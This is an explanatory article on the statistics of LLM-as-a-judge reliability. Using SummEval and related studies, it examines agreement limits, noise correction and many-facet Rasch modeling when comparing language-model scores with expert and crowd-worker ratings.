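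Alpha for fluency can be low even when a model's scores barely change between runs. Suppose a model gives 97 of 100 summaries a 4 and the other three a 5 in each of two runs, but the three are different each time. It repeats its score for 94 summaries, yet alpha is slightly below zero because two sets of scores with so little variation would match that often by chance. Here, alpha is low because the model barely distinguishes between summaries, not because it changes a summary's score from 2 to 5. Its fluency scores are still useless for ranking the summaries.

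The models were less consistent when choosing the better of two conversations in MT-Bench. Alpha between runs was 0.265 for Llama, 0.507 for the DeepSeek distillation and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Haldar and Hockenmaier note that the models agreed with themselves on SummEval more than the human raters agreed with each other. This comparison favors the models, since two runs of one model have much more in common than two people. For a fairer comparison, experts would need to score the same summaries twice, some weeks apart. SummEval has no such data, and Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting it in future studies.

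The obvious way to make a model consistent is to turn off the randomness in its answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on SummaC, a collection of yes-or-no questions about factual errors in summaries. They concluded that it made the models less accurate, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average single run, about as much as it varied between runs. Taking the majority answer from three runs had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen 3 and by more than 2 points for the other two models.

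### From distributions to a cap

Haldar and Hockenmaier then plotted the score distributions of the experts, the crowd workers and the three models for each metric. The plots confirm that the crowd workers' scores hardly changed from one metric to the next, while the experts' did. The models' distributions changed too, so each model distinguished between the metrics. But for any one metric, the experts' and the models' distributions were very different, even for Qwen 3 and the DeepSeek distillation, which agreed best with the experts.

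Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had already found that language models' ratings on SummEval were skewed and inconsistent. They also found that the models preferred text with low perplexity, meaning text whose wording a language model can easily predict, even though none of the four metrics includes predictability as a criterion.

Haldar and Hockenmaier went further. Their inference from the distributions to internal definitions and a cap on agreement takes up a single sentence, but it needs at least five premises:

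1. For the same metric, different kinds of rater produce different score distributions. *Tested:* the plots show this for five kinds of rater.
2. The differences don't come from strictness, scale use or noise. *Not tested:* Haldar and Hockenmaier didn't adjust the scores for any of these before comparing them.
3. The differences come from what each kind of rater takes the metric to mean. *Not tested:* this would require finding out which faults lower each rater's scores, for example by adding a fault to a summary and having everyone score it again.
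4. Each kind of rater keeps its definition. *Not tested on SummEval:* each model had one prompt per metric, so nobody knows whether a different prompt would have changed its scores.
5. Raters with different definitions can't agree beyond some maximum. *Not tested:* Haldar and Hockenmaier don't estimate the maximum or explain how to calculate it.

The models that agreed best with the experts reached an alpha of 0.726 on consistency, if that figure is right, even though their scores were distributed very differently from the experts'. This is also a problem for the argument, because Haldar and Hockenmaier take the different distributions as a sign that agreement can't go much higher. If there is a cap for that metric, it must be at least 0.726, which is not far below the experts' own 0.798.

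The word "internal" is doubtful too. The experts and the models had different instructions, so their written definitions may have differed. The crowd workers offer better evidence for internal definitions because they used the same form as the experts.

### Models from 2026

Llama 3.1, Qwen3-32B and the DeepSeek distillation are now well behind the best models. Newer models repeat their scores more reliably, but it is less clear that their scores are closer to the experts' scores.

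Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) score SummEval using its original guidelines. They averaged the five scores for each of 320 summaries and compared that average with the experts' average, using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, usually with an adjustment for ties. It averaged 0.501 across the four metrics, so the models and the experts agreed on the order of roughly three pairs in four.

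This figure isn't comparable with the alpha of 0.726 from Haldar and Hockenmaier, which comes from the models' best metric and also depends on how strictly each model scores. Three of the five models were small, and Opus ran at low reasoning effort, so a stronger panel might have agreed more. But SummEval has been public since 2020, and Han and Kim warn that it may be in the models' training data, which could make agreement look better than it is. In either case, a tau of 0.501 leaves a lot of disagreement.

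The five models didn't agree especially well with each other either, with an ordinal alpha that averaged 0.577 over the four metrics. On a separate set of 80 summaries, it was 0.755 for consistency, 0.612 for coherence, 0.472 for relevance and 0.341 for fluency. The models agreed least about fluency even with the longer guidelines, so the short prompt that Haldar and Hockenmaier used can't be the only cause of the models' trouble with that metric. The experts, by contrast, agreed much better about fluency than about relevance.

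Run-to-run noise explains little of the disagreement between the newest models. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, ran Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 on SummEval five times each, using the long definitions and including the article for every metric. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average gap between two scores, after dividing the gap by 4, the width of the 1-to-5 scale. Agreement averaged 0.97 between runs of the same model, a gap of about 0.12 points on the scale, and 0.84 between different models, a gap of about 0.64 points.

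The measure doesn't correct for chance, so models that gave nearly every summary a 4 would also look consistent. Han and Kim measured consistency more directly by counting how often a model's score changed between runs. Haiku's score changed in 2% of comparisons, Sonnet's in 6%, Opus's in 9%, Flash-Lite's in 10% and Luna's in 25%.

Nguyen and Ghose also replaced the 1 to 5 rating with a checklist of yes-or-no questions and trained a statistical model to predict human scores from the answers. This reduced the error against human scores on all four metrics and raised agreement between the language models to 0.96. At least part of the gap can therefore be corrected, but these results may overstate how well the method works. On a metric like consistency, where experts give most summaries a 5, a statistical model can keep its error low by predicting scores close to the average. The language models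 would then appear to agree even if their checklist answers differed.

Agreement was higher in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 with crowd workers on the informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness of summaries from five other datasets. Kendall's tau between a model and the crowd workers' average ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, and the models matched the majority preference on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs. The two ranges are not fully consistent, because without ties those percentages would correspond to a tau of only 0.43 to 0.68.

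The crowd workers in that study were also very different from SummEval's. They first had to score 20 sample items much as an expert had, and only 167 of 787 candidates passed. The researchers later excluded anyone whose scores differed too much from the other workers'. The results show that current models can agree fairly well with people selected for agreeing with experts and with each other.

Models come closer still to human ratings when the quality they rate is simpler. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten models' ratings of the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences with human averages. The average alpha with the human ratings was about 0.96 for sentiment and between 0.91 and 0.94 for toxicity, depending on how detailed the prompt was. The sentences were written to cover a wide range of sentiment and toxicity, which makes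 a high alpha easier to reach than on SummEval's mostly fluent and truthful summaries. The choice of model still affected the scores more than the prompt or the rating scale did.

The choice of model can greatly affect the scores that summaries receive. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same 1,000 Bangla summaries. For coherence, GPT-5.2 gave them an average of 8.00 out of 10, and Claude gave 7.21. GPT-5.2 found no invented content in any of the summaries, while Claude found some in 25.5% of them. Five human annotators then reviewed 100 cases in which the two models disagreed and sided with Claude in 84%. GPT-5.2 had been giving summaries with minor factual errors high scores for faithfulness. It may have missed those errors, or detected them and treated them as too small to count.

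## How far a difference in distributions or definitions limits agreement

If different definitions cap agreement, as Haldar and Hockenmaier concluded, we should be able to calculate the cap. We can easily calculate how much a difference in score distributions limits how often two raters agree. But we learn little about definitions from this limit, because shifting and stretching one rater's scores removes most of it. A difference in definitions lowers the correlation between raters, and we have to allow for noise to measure this.

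### Exact agreement and kappa

Take two invented raters, D and E, who score the same 100 summaries:

| Score | Summaries given this score by D | By E | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| 5 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 50 |

D gives 15 summaries a 4 and E gives 40, so they can both give a 4 to at most 15 summaries. The same reasoning applies to every score on the scale. Exact agreement therefore can't exceed the sum of the smaller shares at each score, which is 50% here.

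This also limits Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares at each point of the scale, summed over all points. For D and E it is 0.26, so kappa can't exceed (0.50 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.32.

D and E could still agree fairly well about which summaries are better. If they rank the summaries in the same order, as far as ties allow, the Pearson correlation between their scores is 0.82, even though they give the same score only 27% of the time. To give the same score 50% of the time, they would have to differ by more on the other summaries. D would have to give a 5 to three summaries that E gave a 1, and the correlation would fall to 0.41.

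Rao and Callison-Burch give a yes-or-no example that happens to reach the limit. A person marks 10 items out of 100 as meeting a criterion, and a language model marks five of those 10 and no others. They agree on 95% of the items, the most possible when one marks 10% of items and the other marks 5%, but kappa is only 0.64 and the correlation 0.69. The model may be applying the same criterion as the person but require stronger evidence before it answers yes.

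### Krippendorff's alpha

For alpha with interval distance, we can calculate the limit from means and standard deviations alone. Suppose one expert and one crowd worker score the same large set of summaries. Let s1 and s2 be the standard deviations of their scores, d the difference between their means and r the correlation between them. The observed disagreement is then

D_o = s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2 + d²

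The expected disagreement is twice the variance of the pooled scores. With equal numbers of scores from each rater, that variance is (s1² + s2²)/2 + d²/4, so

D_e = s1² + s2² + d²/2

Since α = 1 − D_o / D_e, it follows that

α = (2·r·s1·s2 − d²/2) / (s1² + s2² + d²/2)

This leaves out a correction for small samples. The correction matters with five summaries but is negligible with 1,600.

In Choi and colleagues' data, experts give fluency a mean score of 4.673, with a standard deviation of 0.806, and crowd workers give it 3.716, with a standard deviation of 0.925. The means differ by 0.957. If the two groups' scores were perfectly correlated, the numerator of alpha would be 2 × 0.806 × 0.925 − 0.957² / 2 = 1.03 and the denominator would be 0.806² + 0.925² + 0.957² / 2 = 1.96. Alpha would then be 0.53, well below the usual threshold of 0.67 for acceptable agreement.

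Here are the results for all four metrics:

| Metric | Difference in means | Alpha if r = 1 | Alpha if r = 1 and the means were equal | Alpha if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| Fluency | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Relevance | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The values for r = 1 are slightly too high, because two sets of whole-number scores can correlate perfectly only if their distributions have the same shape, and the experts' fluency scores are much more concentrated at the top of the scale. For D and E, whose distributions differ in a similar way, the highest possible correlation is 0.82 and the highest possible alpha is 0.50.

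Haldar and Hockenmaier used ordinal distance, so these limits don't apply directly to their figures. But the ordinal distance between two scores is the squared difference between their average ranks in the pool, so the same formula works if we replace each score with its average rank. This requires the full distributions, not just the means and standard deviations. For D and E, using ranks lowers the highest possible alpha from 0.50 to 0.27, because so many scores are 4s and 5s. A mismatch in distributions can therefore lower ordinal alpha more than the table suggests, especially on fluency.

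The limit also depends on the coefficient. For large samples, Cohen's kappa with squared distances equals 2·r·s1·s2 / (s1² + s2² + d²). Its maximum for fluency is 0.62, compared with 0.53 for alpha. Kappa's maximum is higher because kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own distribution, while alpha pools the two. Pooling makes sense if the raters are interchangeable. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that Krippendorff made this a condition for using alpha to measure reliability, and that people and language models don't meet it.

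### Why distributions don't reveal definitions

Adding 0.957 to every crowd worker's fluency score removes most of this limit, raising the maximum α from 0.53 to 0.99. If we also rescale the scores so that the standard deviations match, the formula reduces to α = r. Neither step changes anyone's ranking of the summaries or requires knowing what the raters were looking for, so raters may share a definition of fluency even when the maximum is low.

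For D and E, the same two steps raise the maximum from 0.50 to 0.79 and then to 0.82. The rest of the gap remains because D gives 75 summaries a 5 while E distinguishes between them, and rescaling can't recover distinctions that D didn't record. But D and E needn't define the metric differently, since D may see the same differences as E and still think that all 75 summaries deserve the same score.

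Language models' scores show the same effect. Elangovan and colleagues compared the experts' median relevance score for each summary with the median score from each of two older judges, G-Eval (which uses GPT-4) and Mistral Large 2. Spearman's correlation with the experts was almost identical, at 0.53 for G-Eval and 0.54 for Mistral, but ordinal alpha was 0.25 for G-Eval and 0.38 for Mistral. The two judges ranked the summaries about equally well, so Mistral's higher alpha is not enough to show that it applied a definition of relevance much closer to the experts'.

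Shifting scores to equalize the two groups' means doesn't change how strongly the scores correlate. On fluency, the correlation between one expert and one crowd worker is only about 0.04, calculated by the same method that gave 0.05 for the correlation between the two groups' averages. With a correlation this low, equalizing the means raises alpha from about −0.2 to just above zero.

Conversely, raters with identical distributions can still use different definitions, as in the treaty example. Suppose one rater scores 100 summaries only on brevity and another only on grammar, and both give each score from 1 to 5 to exactly 20 summaries. Their distributions would allow perfect agreement, but if brevity is unrelated to grammar, the two raters will give the same score only 20% of the time, and alpha will be about zero.

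Relevance in SummEval comes close to this. Of the four metrics, it has the most similar expert and crowd-worker means, and its limit on alpha is 0.97. But the correlation between the two groups' average relevance scores is only about 0.07.

### How much noise lowers a correlation

Correlation ignores strictness, so it is a better place to look for a difference in definitions. But noise lowers it too. Imagine that a group's average score for a summary has two parts: the score that a very large group of the same kind of raters would give, which is what the group really measures, and random noise. Noise that is independent between the two groups makes each set of scores more spread out without making them rise and fall together. As a result,

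observed correlation = correlation between what the groups measure × √(reliability of group 1's average × reliability of group 2's average)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root recovers the correlation between what the two groups measure. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation.

The reliabilities published for SummEval are for single ratings, not averages. Averaging k independent raters divides the noise variance by k, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

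reliability of an average of k raters = k·R / (1 + (k − 1)·R)

where R is the reliability of a single rating. For consistency, R is 0.495 for the crowd workers and 0.899 for the experts:

- Five crowd workers: 5 × 0.495 / (1 + 4 × 0.495) = 0.83
- Three experts: 3 × 0.899 / (1 + 2 × 0.899) = 0.96

If both groups were measuring the same thing, their averages could still correlate at √(0.83 × 0.96) = 0.89 despite the noise. The actual correlation is about 0.01.

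| Metric | Reliability of five crowd workers' average | Reliability of three experts' average | Highest correlation that noise allows | Estimated actual correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Consistency | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Relevance | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

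The reliabilities in this table count constant differences in strictness between the experts as noise, although such differences can't lower a correlation. Not counting them as noise would raise the limits by at most 0.02. The corrected values are also too small to tell apart. Two unrelated sets of 1,600 scores would typically have a correlation about 0.025 away from zero by chance, and probably further here because the summaries come from only 100 articles.

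The formula shows precisely how a difference in definitions caps agreement. Suppose that what experts and crowd workers mean by consistency correlates at 0.5. Scores from one rater in each group would then correlate at 0.33 on average, and the average scores of three experts and five crowd workers at 0.45. Adding more raters would bring the correlation closer to 0.5 but never above it. We have to estimate this cap from paired scores, separately for each metric and each pair of rater populations, because a chart of score distributions doesn't show it.

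A corrected correlation somewhat below 1 wouldn't prove that definitions differ, because differences in how raters use the scale can also lower it. D and E rank the summaries the same way apart from ties, but their correlation is only 0.82 for this reason. Differences in scale use can't, however, turn a shared ranking into a correlation near zero. On these figures, either the crowd workers and experts were judging almost unrelated things, or there is an error in the calculation or the data.

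### What could be wrong with the calculation

The experts' errors weren't independent, because they saw each other's scores before the second round. This probably makes both their reliability and the limit of 0.89 look higher than they are. As a rough check, if we replace the experts' 0.899 with 0.413, their first-round alpha for all metrics together, the limit falls to 0.75, which is still far above 0.01.

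Shared reactions to an article are a more serious problem. Every crowd worker saw the reference summary alongside the others, and the quality of the references varied. If the reference for one article was terrible, all 16 summaries of that article may have looked good by comparison. The crowd workers would then agree partly because they reacted to the same reference, and the reliability formula would count this as agreement about the summaries.

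Suppose that 0.40 of the crowd workers' reliability of 0.495 came from such article effects and only 0.095 from the summaries. If the experts' scores had no article effects, we would still expect a correlation of about 0.39 on consistency. Nearly all of the crowd workers' agreement would have to come from article effects for the correlation to fall to 0.05. Subtracting each article's average score before calculating the reliabilities and correlations would remove these effects.

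The calculation is no help if the released file pairs the crowd scores with the wrong summaries, because it would then count the whole loss of correlation as a difference in definitions. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) reports coding errors in published evaluations, including cases where researchers loaded the wrong system outputs, though its abstract does not discuss SummEval. If only summaries of the same article were mixed up, the two groups' average scores for each article might still correlate, which anyone with the data could check.

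Cong and colleagues compared human raters with language models by estimating each summary's overall quality twice, once from the human scores and once from the scores of seven open models with at least 7 billion parameters. The Spearman correlation between the two estimates was 0.41 with all eight human raters and 0.69 with only the experts.

We would expect a drop of about this size if the crowd scores were unrelated to the experts' and the models' scores. If the averages of the three experts and the five crowd workers are unrelated but equally spread out, the average of all eight raters correlates with the experts' average at 3 / √(3² + 5²) = 0.51. Including the crowd scores would then lower the experts' correlation with the models from 0.69 to about 0.35. So the experts and the models agree reasonably well, but the crowd agrees with neither. This is equally consistent with misplaced scores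 in the file and with crowd workers having their own idea of quality.

A crowd could plausibly agree mostly with itself. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2022) recruited Mechanical Turk workers for summarization tasks and found that they agreed strongly with each other but less than expected with experts. But a correlation of almost exactly zero is much more extreme than what they found.

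### Judging models against uncertain human scores

Noise in human scores also makes it hard to tell how good a language-model judge is. A common test is whether the model's scores agree with people's scores as closely as people's scores agree with each other. But when human scores are noisy, a model can pass this test while measuring something noticeably different from what people measure.

On relevance, the average correlation between two experts is about 0.51. A perfect judge that always gave the experts' noise-free score would correlate with a single expert at √0.51 = 0.72, and with the average of three experts at 0.87. A model can therefore beat 0.51 easily and still be far from perfect. Elangovan and colleagues ran Mistral 20 times on each summary, and its average relevance score had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the experts' average. That is better than one expert does against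 another. Corrected for the noise in the experts' average, it is only about 0.70, so noise explains less than half of the shortfall from 1. (This is approximate, since the correction is meant for Pearson's correlation.)

A model's measured agreement with humans depends on which human scores it is compared with, even when the model's own scores stay the same. Mistral's Spearman correlation on relevance was 0.42 against a single expert and 0.54 against the median of all three experts.

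Elangovan and colleagues argue that a single figure for the whole dataset can hide a model's weaknesses, and they recommend grouping items by how much the human raters agreed. These are their ordinal alphas for coherence:

| Summaries | Share of dataset | Experts with each other | Mistral's median with experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| All three experts gave the same score | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
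| All three experts gave different scores | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Mistral looks almost as good as an expert overall, better than the experts where they disagreed, and much worse where they were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern on MNLI, a dataset where five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Claude 3 Sonnet matched the human majority slightly better than people matched each other (alpha of 0.72 versus 0.70), but where all five people agreed, its alpha was 0.83, compared with 1.00 for the people.

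Part of this pattern comes from how the groups were formed. If we select the summaries on which three experts agree, their alpha must be 1, and a fourth expert would fall short of that too. This doesn't explain Mistral's own drop from 0.55 to 0.35, which probably comes from how it used the scale. The experts agreed most often at the ends of the scale, while Mistral never gave a 1 for coherence and rarely gave a 5. Its Spearman correlation with the experts was higher on the unanimous summaries (0.62) than on the most disputed ones (0.57), so it ranked the clear cases at least as well as the unclear ones but scored them too close to the middle.

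The warning about noisy labels still holds, because a judge that answers at random can look better than a person when the human labels are poor enough. Elangovan and colleagues showed this by simulating such a judge. Suppose two people label items yes or no and agree on only 40% of them. A coin toss would agree with either person 50% of the time, more often than they agree with each other. If the two people agreed on 80% of the items, they would agree with each other more often than the coin toss agreed with either of them.

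Elangovan and colleagues propose supplementing alpha and correlation by grouping summaries by the experts' median score and comparing the human and model distributions within each group. This would reveal the mismatch between the two raters who judge brevity and grammar, because one rater's scores would be spread over the whole scale even among summaries to which the other gave a 5. But it can't be used to distinguish a stricter rater from one who defines the metric differently. A model that always scored one point below unanimous experts would get the worst possible result in every group, even though it ranked the summaries exactly as they did.

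All these methods need someone to decide which human scores to trust. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which tests whether language models can find labeling errors, notes that SummEval has no single correct score for a summary. It therefore uses the experts' scores as the standard and checks the crowd scores against them. This choice greatly affects how well a model appears to agree with people. If the released crowd scores are taken at face value, a model that perfectly reproduced the experts' noise-free scores would have a correlation of less than 0.1 with the crowd workers' average on every metric.

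## Separating a rater's strictness from what the rater is judging

Shifting one rater's scores to match another's corrects for a difference in strictness between two raters. This is harder for exam boards, because different examiners mark different students, and a student shouldn't fail because their examiner was strict. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates the strictness of all the examiners together with the quality of all the work they marked. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied this kind of modeling to human labels, and Cong and colleagues applied it to SummEval. If the model properly removes the effect of strictness, any remaining disagreement needs another explanation. One possibility is that the raters define the metric differently.

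### The many-facet Rasch model

In the version that Cong and colleagues used, the chance of each score depends on four things:

log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

- θ is the quality of the summary.
- ρ is the strictness of the rater.
- δ is the difficulty of the metric, meaning how hard it is to get a high score on it.
- τ_c is the threshold between the scores c and c + 1. A five-point scale has four thresholds.

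The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater gives the higher of two neighboring scores. Every term on the right is measured in logits. One extra logit of quality multiplies those odds by about 2.7, and one extra logit of strictness cancels that increase.

Take an invented summary with a quality of 1.0, a slightly strict rater (0.5) and a slightly easy metric (−0.5). Then θ − ρ − δ = 1.0. If the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, subtracting each one from 1.0 gives log odds of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for the four steps up the scale. Adding these up step by step gives each score a weight, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives its probability:

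| Score | Running total | Weight (e to that power) | Probability | Score × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.057 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.257 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.424 | 1.695 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.257 | 1.285 |
| All | | 212.4 | 1.000 | 3.87 |

The expected score is 3.87. If the rater gives a 2, the residual (the part of the score the Rasch model can't account for) is 2 − 3.87 = −1.87.

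A rater one logit more lenient would have an expected score of 4.48, which is 0.61 higher. For a weaker summary with an expected score of 3.00, the same extra leniency would add 0.87. Having leniency add less near the top of the scale is more realistic than adding a constant to every score, since even a very lenient rater can't give more than a 5.

The method makes strong assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes common versions for assuming that a rater is equally strict with every text and doesn't change over the course of the work. The standard version also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. In Cong and colleagues' version, all the raters in a group also share the same four thresholds, so a rater who never gives a 1 or a 5 appears to be making errors. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a more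 flexible alternative that gives each version of a judge's prompt its own thresholds and its own discrimination (how sharply the scores respond to quality).

### Estimated quality in SummEval

Cong and colleagues had 17 open-weight language models, of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, score all 1,600 summaries on each metric separately. They fitted one Rasch model to these scores and another to the eight human raters' scores. The two estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37, whereas the rank correlation between the experts and the seven largest models was 0.69.

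Rater strictness could hardly have been holding these correlations down before the Rasch model removed it. In SummEval, every rater scores every summary, so a strict rater lowers all the totals. With no scores missing, this type of Rasch model ranks the summaries by their total scores, so adding up the ratings would have given practically the same rank correlations. Sunkavalli, who had a similarly complete set of essay grades, calls the Rasch model "a convenience, not a rescue" in this situation. The model is most useful when different raters score different texts, as SummEval's crowd workers probably did, but it requires a record of who gave each score.

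Noise doesn't explain the 0.37 correlation either. Cong and colleagues put the reliability of estimated quality at 0.86 for the human raters and 0.95 for the language models, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.90. These reliabilities are probably too high, because they treat a summary's 32 human scores as independent, while a halo effect would make the scores partly repeat each other. Even so, the correlation is probably low mainly because the human estimate mixes experts' scores with crowd workers' scores.

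The usual checks of the Rasch model didn't reveal this. Across all the human scores, the standardized residuals averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, which Cong and colleagues took as a sign of adequate fit. So a panel can pass these checks even when its two halves are judging nearly unrelated things.

The 0.69 correlation in overall quality between the experts and the larger language models does not show that they define each metric the same way, because each estimate of quality combines all four metrics. If the experts take points off fluency for "camera camera camera" and a language model takes the same number off relevance, their totals for the summary will match even though they disagree about what both metrics cover.

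### Residual hardness

Cong and colleagues then looked at what the Rasch model left unexplained. For each summary and metric, they averaged the absolute values of the residuals over all the raters in a group and called the result "residual hardness". For example, if three raters have residuals of −1.5, 0.5 and 1.0, the residual hardness is 1.0.

They counted a case (one summary on one metric) as hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median:

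| Metric | Hard for language models | Hard for humans | Language models minus humans, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 34.8% | 57.3% | −22.5 |
| Consistency | 74.7% | 50.8% | +23.9 |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% | −0.1 |
| Relevance | 41.6% | 43.0% | −1.4 |

Cong and colleagues suggest that language models struggle to check facts against an article, while humans apply more varied standards to coherence. The consistency gap was 26.2 points when they compared only the experts with the larger language models, so the smallest models and the crowd workers aren't its only cause.

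The cutoff is each group's own median, so half of all cases are hard for each group by definition. The 74.7% for consistency therefore doesn't mean that the language models scored three-quarters of the summaries wrongly. It also forces their rates for the other three metrics to average 41.8%, which accounts for about half of coherence's distance below 50%. The table shows which metrics fit the Rasch model worst within each group, but not whether coherence is harder for humans or for language models in absolute terms.

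Humans and language models mostly had large residuals on different cases. Over the 6,400 combinations of summary and metric, residual hardness correlated at 0.145 between the two groups, or 0.089 on ranks. Between the experts and the larger language models, the rank correlation was 0.092. Noise must have lowered these correlations somewhat, since an average of three or eight residuals is not very stable. Cong and colleagues give no reliability for residual hardness, so we don't know how high the correlations could have been.

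The mismatch is partly predictable. Cong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features of the article and summary to predict which cases were easy for humans but hard for language models. Given one such case and one other case, both chosen at random, it picked the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For consistency, the useful features included the number of digits and negations in the summary, which fits the idea that language models have trouble checking details. But the classifier's predictions are weak evidence about any particular summary.

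### Why the residuals don't isolate definitions

Residual hardness contains more than differences in how raters define the metrics, because the Rasch model gives each summary only one quality value for all four metrics. This makes residual hardness less useful for finding those differences.

Every rater might give a well-written summary of an event that never happened a 5 for coherence, fluency and relevance, and a 1 for consistency. If the raters are equally strict and the metrics equally difficult, the Rasch model's expected score for every metric is the average, 4. The residual for consistency is then −3 for every rater. By Cong and colleagues' measure this is a very hard case, although the raters agree perfectly and the answer is obvious.

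Cong and colleagues warn that residual hardness may reflect structure the Rasch model leaves out, and one of their checks suggests that this matters more for the language models. They compared residual hardness with how much the raters agreed on each case. For humans, the correlation was between −0.83 and −0.87 on every metric, so residual hardness was nearly a measure of disagreement. For language models, the correlation was only between −0.37 and −0.62, so much of their residual hardness must come from something other than disagreement on the individual case. A difference between metrics, as in the invented example, is an obvious candidate.

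Cong and colleagues also tried a version that lets each rater be stricter on some metrics than on others. Residual hardness still correlated only weakly between humans and language models (0.277, or 0.122 on ranks). This version can represent a rater who is harsh about fluency and generous about relevance, but not a summary that is fluent and false.

Isolating raters' definitions of the metrics would take three changes. First, each summary needs a separate quality value for each metric. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) did something similar for language learners' essays in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, fitting a separate Rasch model for each aspect of the writing. Second, each rater needs individual thresholds, so that habits of scale use don't end up in the residuals. Third, each rater has to score some summaries twice, so that we can estimate noise. These changes would isolate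 a rater's stable tendency to favor particular summaries on a particular metric, but they still wouldn't reveal what the rater was responding to.

Research on hate speech has come closer to answering that question. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each survey question fixed at values estimated from human raters, then placed nine language models on the same scale. All nine were more likely to find hatefulness than the median human. They then added a term for each pairing of model and survey question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The models were especially likely to label a comment hate speech, but less likely than expected to rate it as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide.

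This could mean that the language models apply a narrower definition of dehumanization, or only that they need stronger evidence of it. The added terms alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so Sachdeva and Boudol read the comments with the largest disagreements. The language models seemed to read the severe questions more literally than people did, but to apply the general hate speech label more broadly. In another version of the analysis, the added terms depended on which group a comment targeted, and 82 of 126 were significant. The equivalent for SummEval would be a term for each pair of rater population and type of fault, such as crowd workers and repeated words.

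### How much strictness varies in essay grading

Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, whose hypotheses and analyses were fixed in advance, shows how large differences in strictness can be compared with other disagreement. Each of the twelve language models graded every Brazilian essay three times, so Sunkavalli could divide the variation in their scores into parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
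|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Some language models are stricter than others | 16.7% |
| Particular language models favor particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same language model changes its score between runs | 7.8% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| Particular language models favor particular topics | 1.0% |

The second and fourth rows correspond to strictness and noise. Any difference in definitions that affects how the essays rank would appear mainly in the third row, along with some differences in scale use. In these data, strictness accounted for slightly more disagreement than differences in definitions could have.

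Sunkavalli also compared eleven of the language models with trained human graders on four sets of English essays. The gap between the strictest and most lenient language model was 15% to 33% of the scoring range, while the two human raters differed by only 0.7% to 1.0%. Because eleven raters will usually be further apart than two, Sunkavalli compared standard deviations as well, and the language models' strictness still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'. That ratio may be too high if each set of human scores pools several people whose differences average out. All eleven language models were stricter than the humans on all four sets.

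But *Judging the Judges*, another study that used the many-facet Rasch model, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on an English writing assessment. Strictness also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the language models stayed in nearly the same order from strict to lenient (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording the English instructions changed the order much more (0.56).

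The language models also seemed to compress their grades toward the middle. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, they scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays an average of 62 points above the human score, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. But some essays have very high human scores partly because the grader happened to be generous, and a second grader would tend to score them lower. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human's scores and compared the language models with the other human. The compression was clear in two of the four sets, absent in one and reversed in the last.

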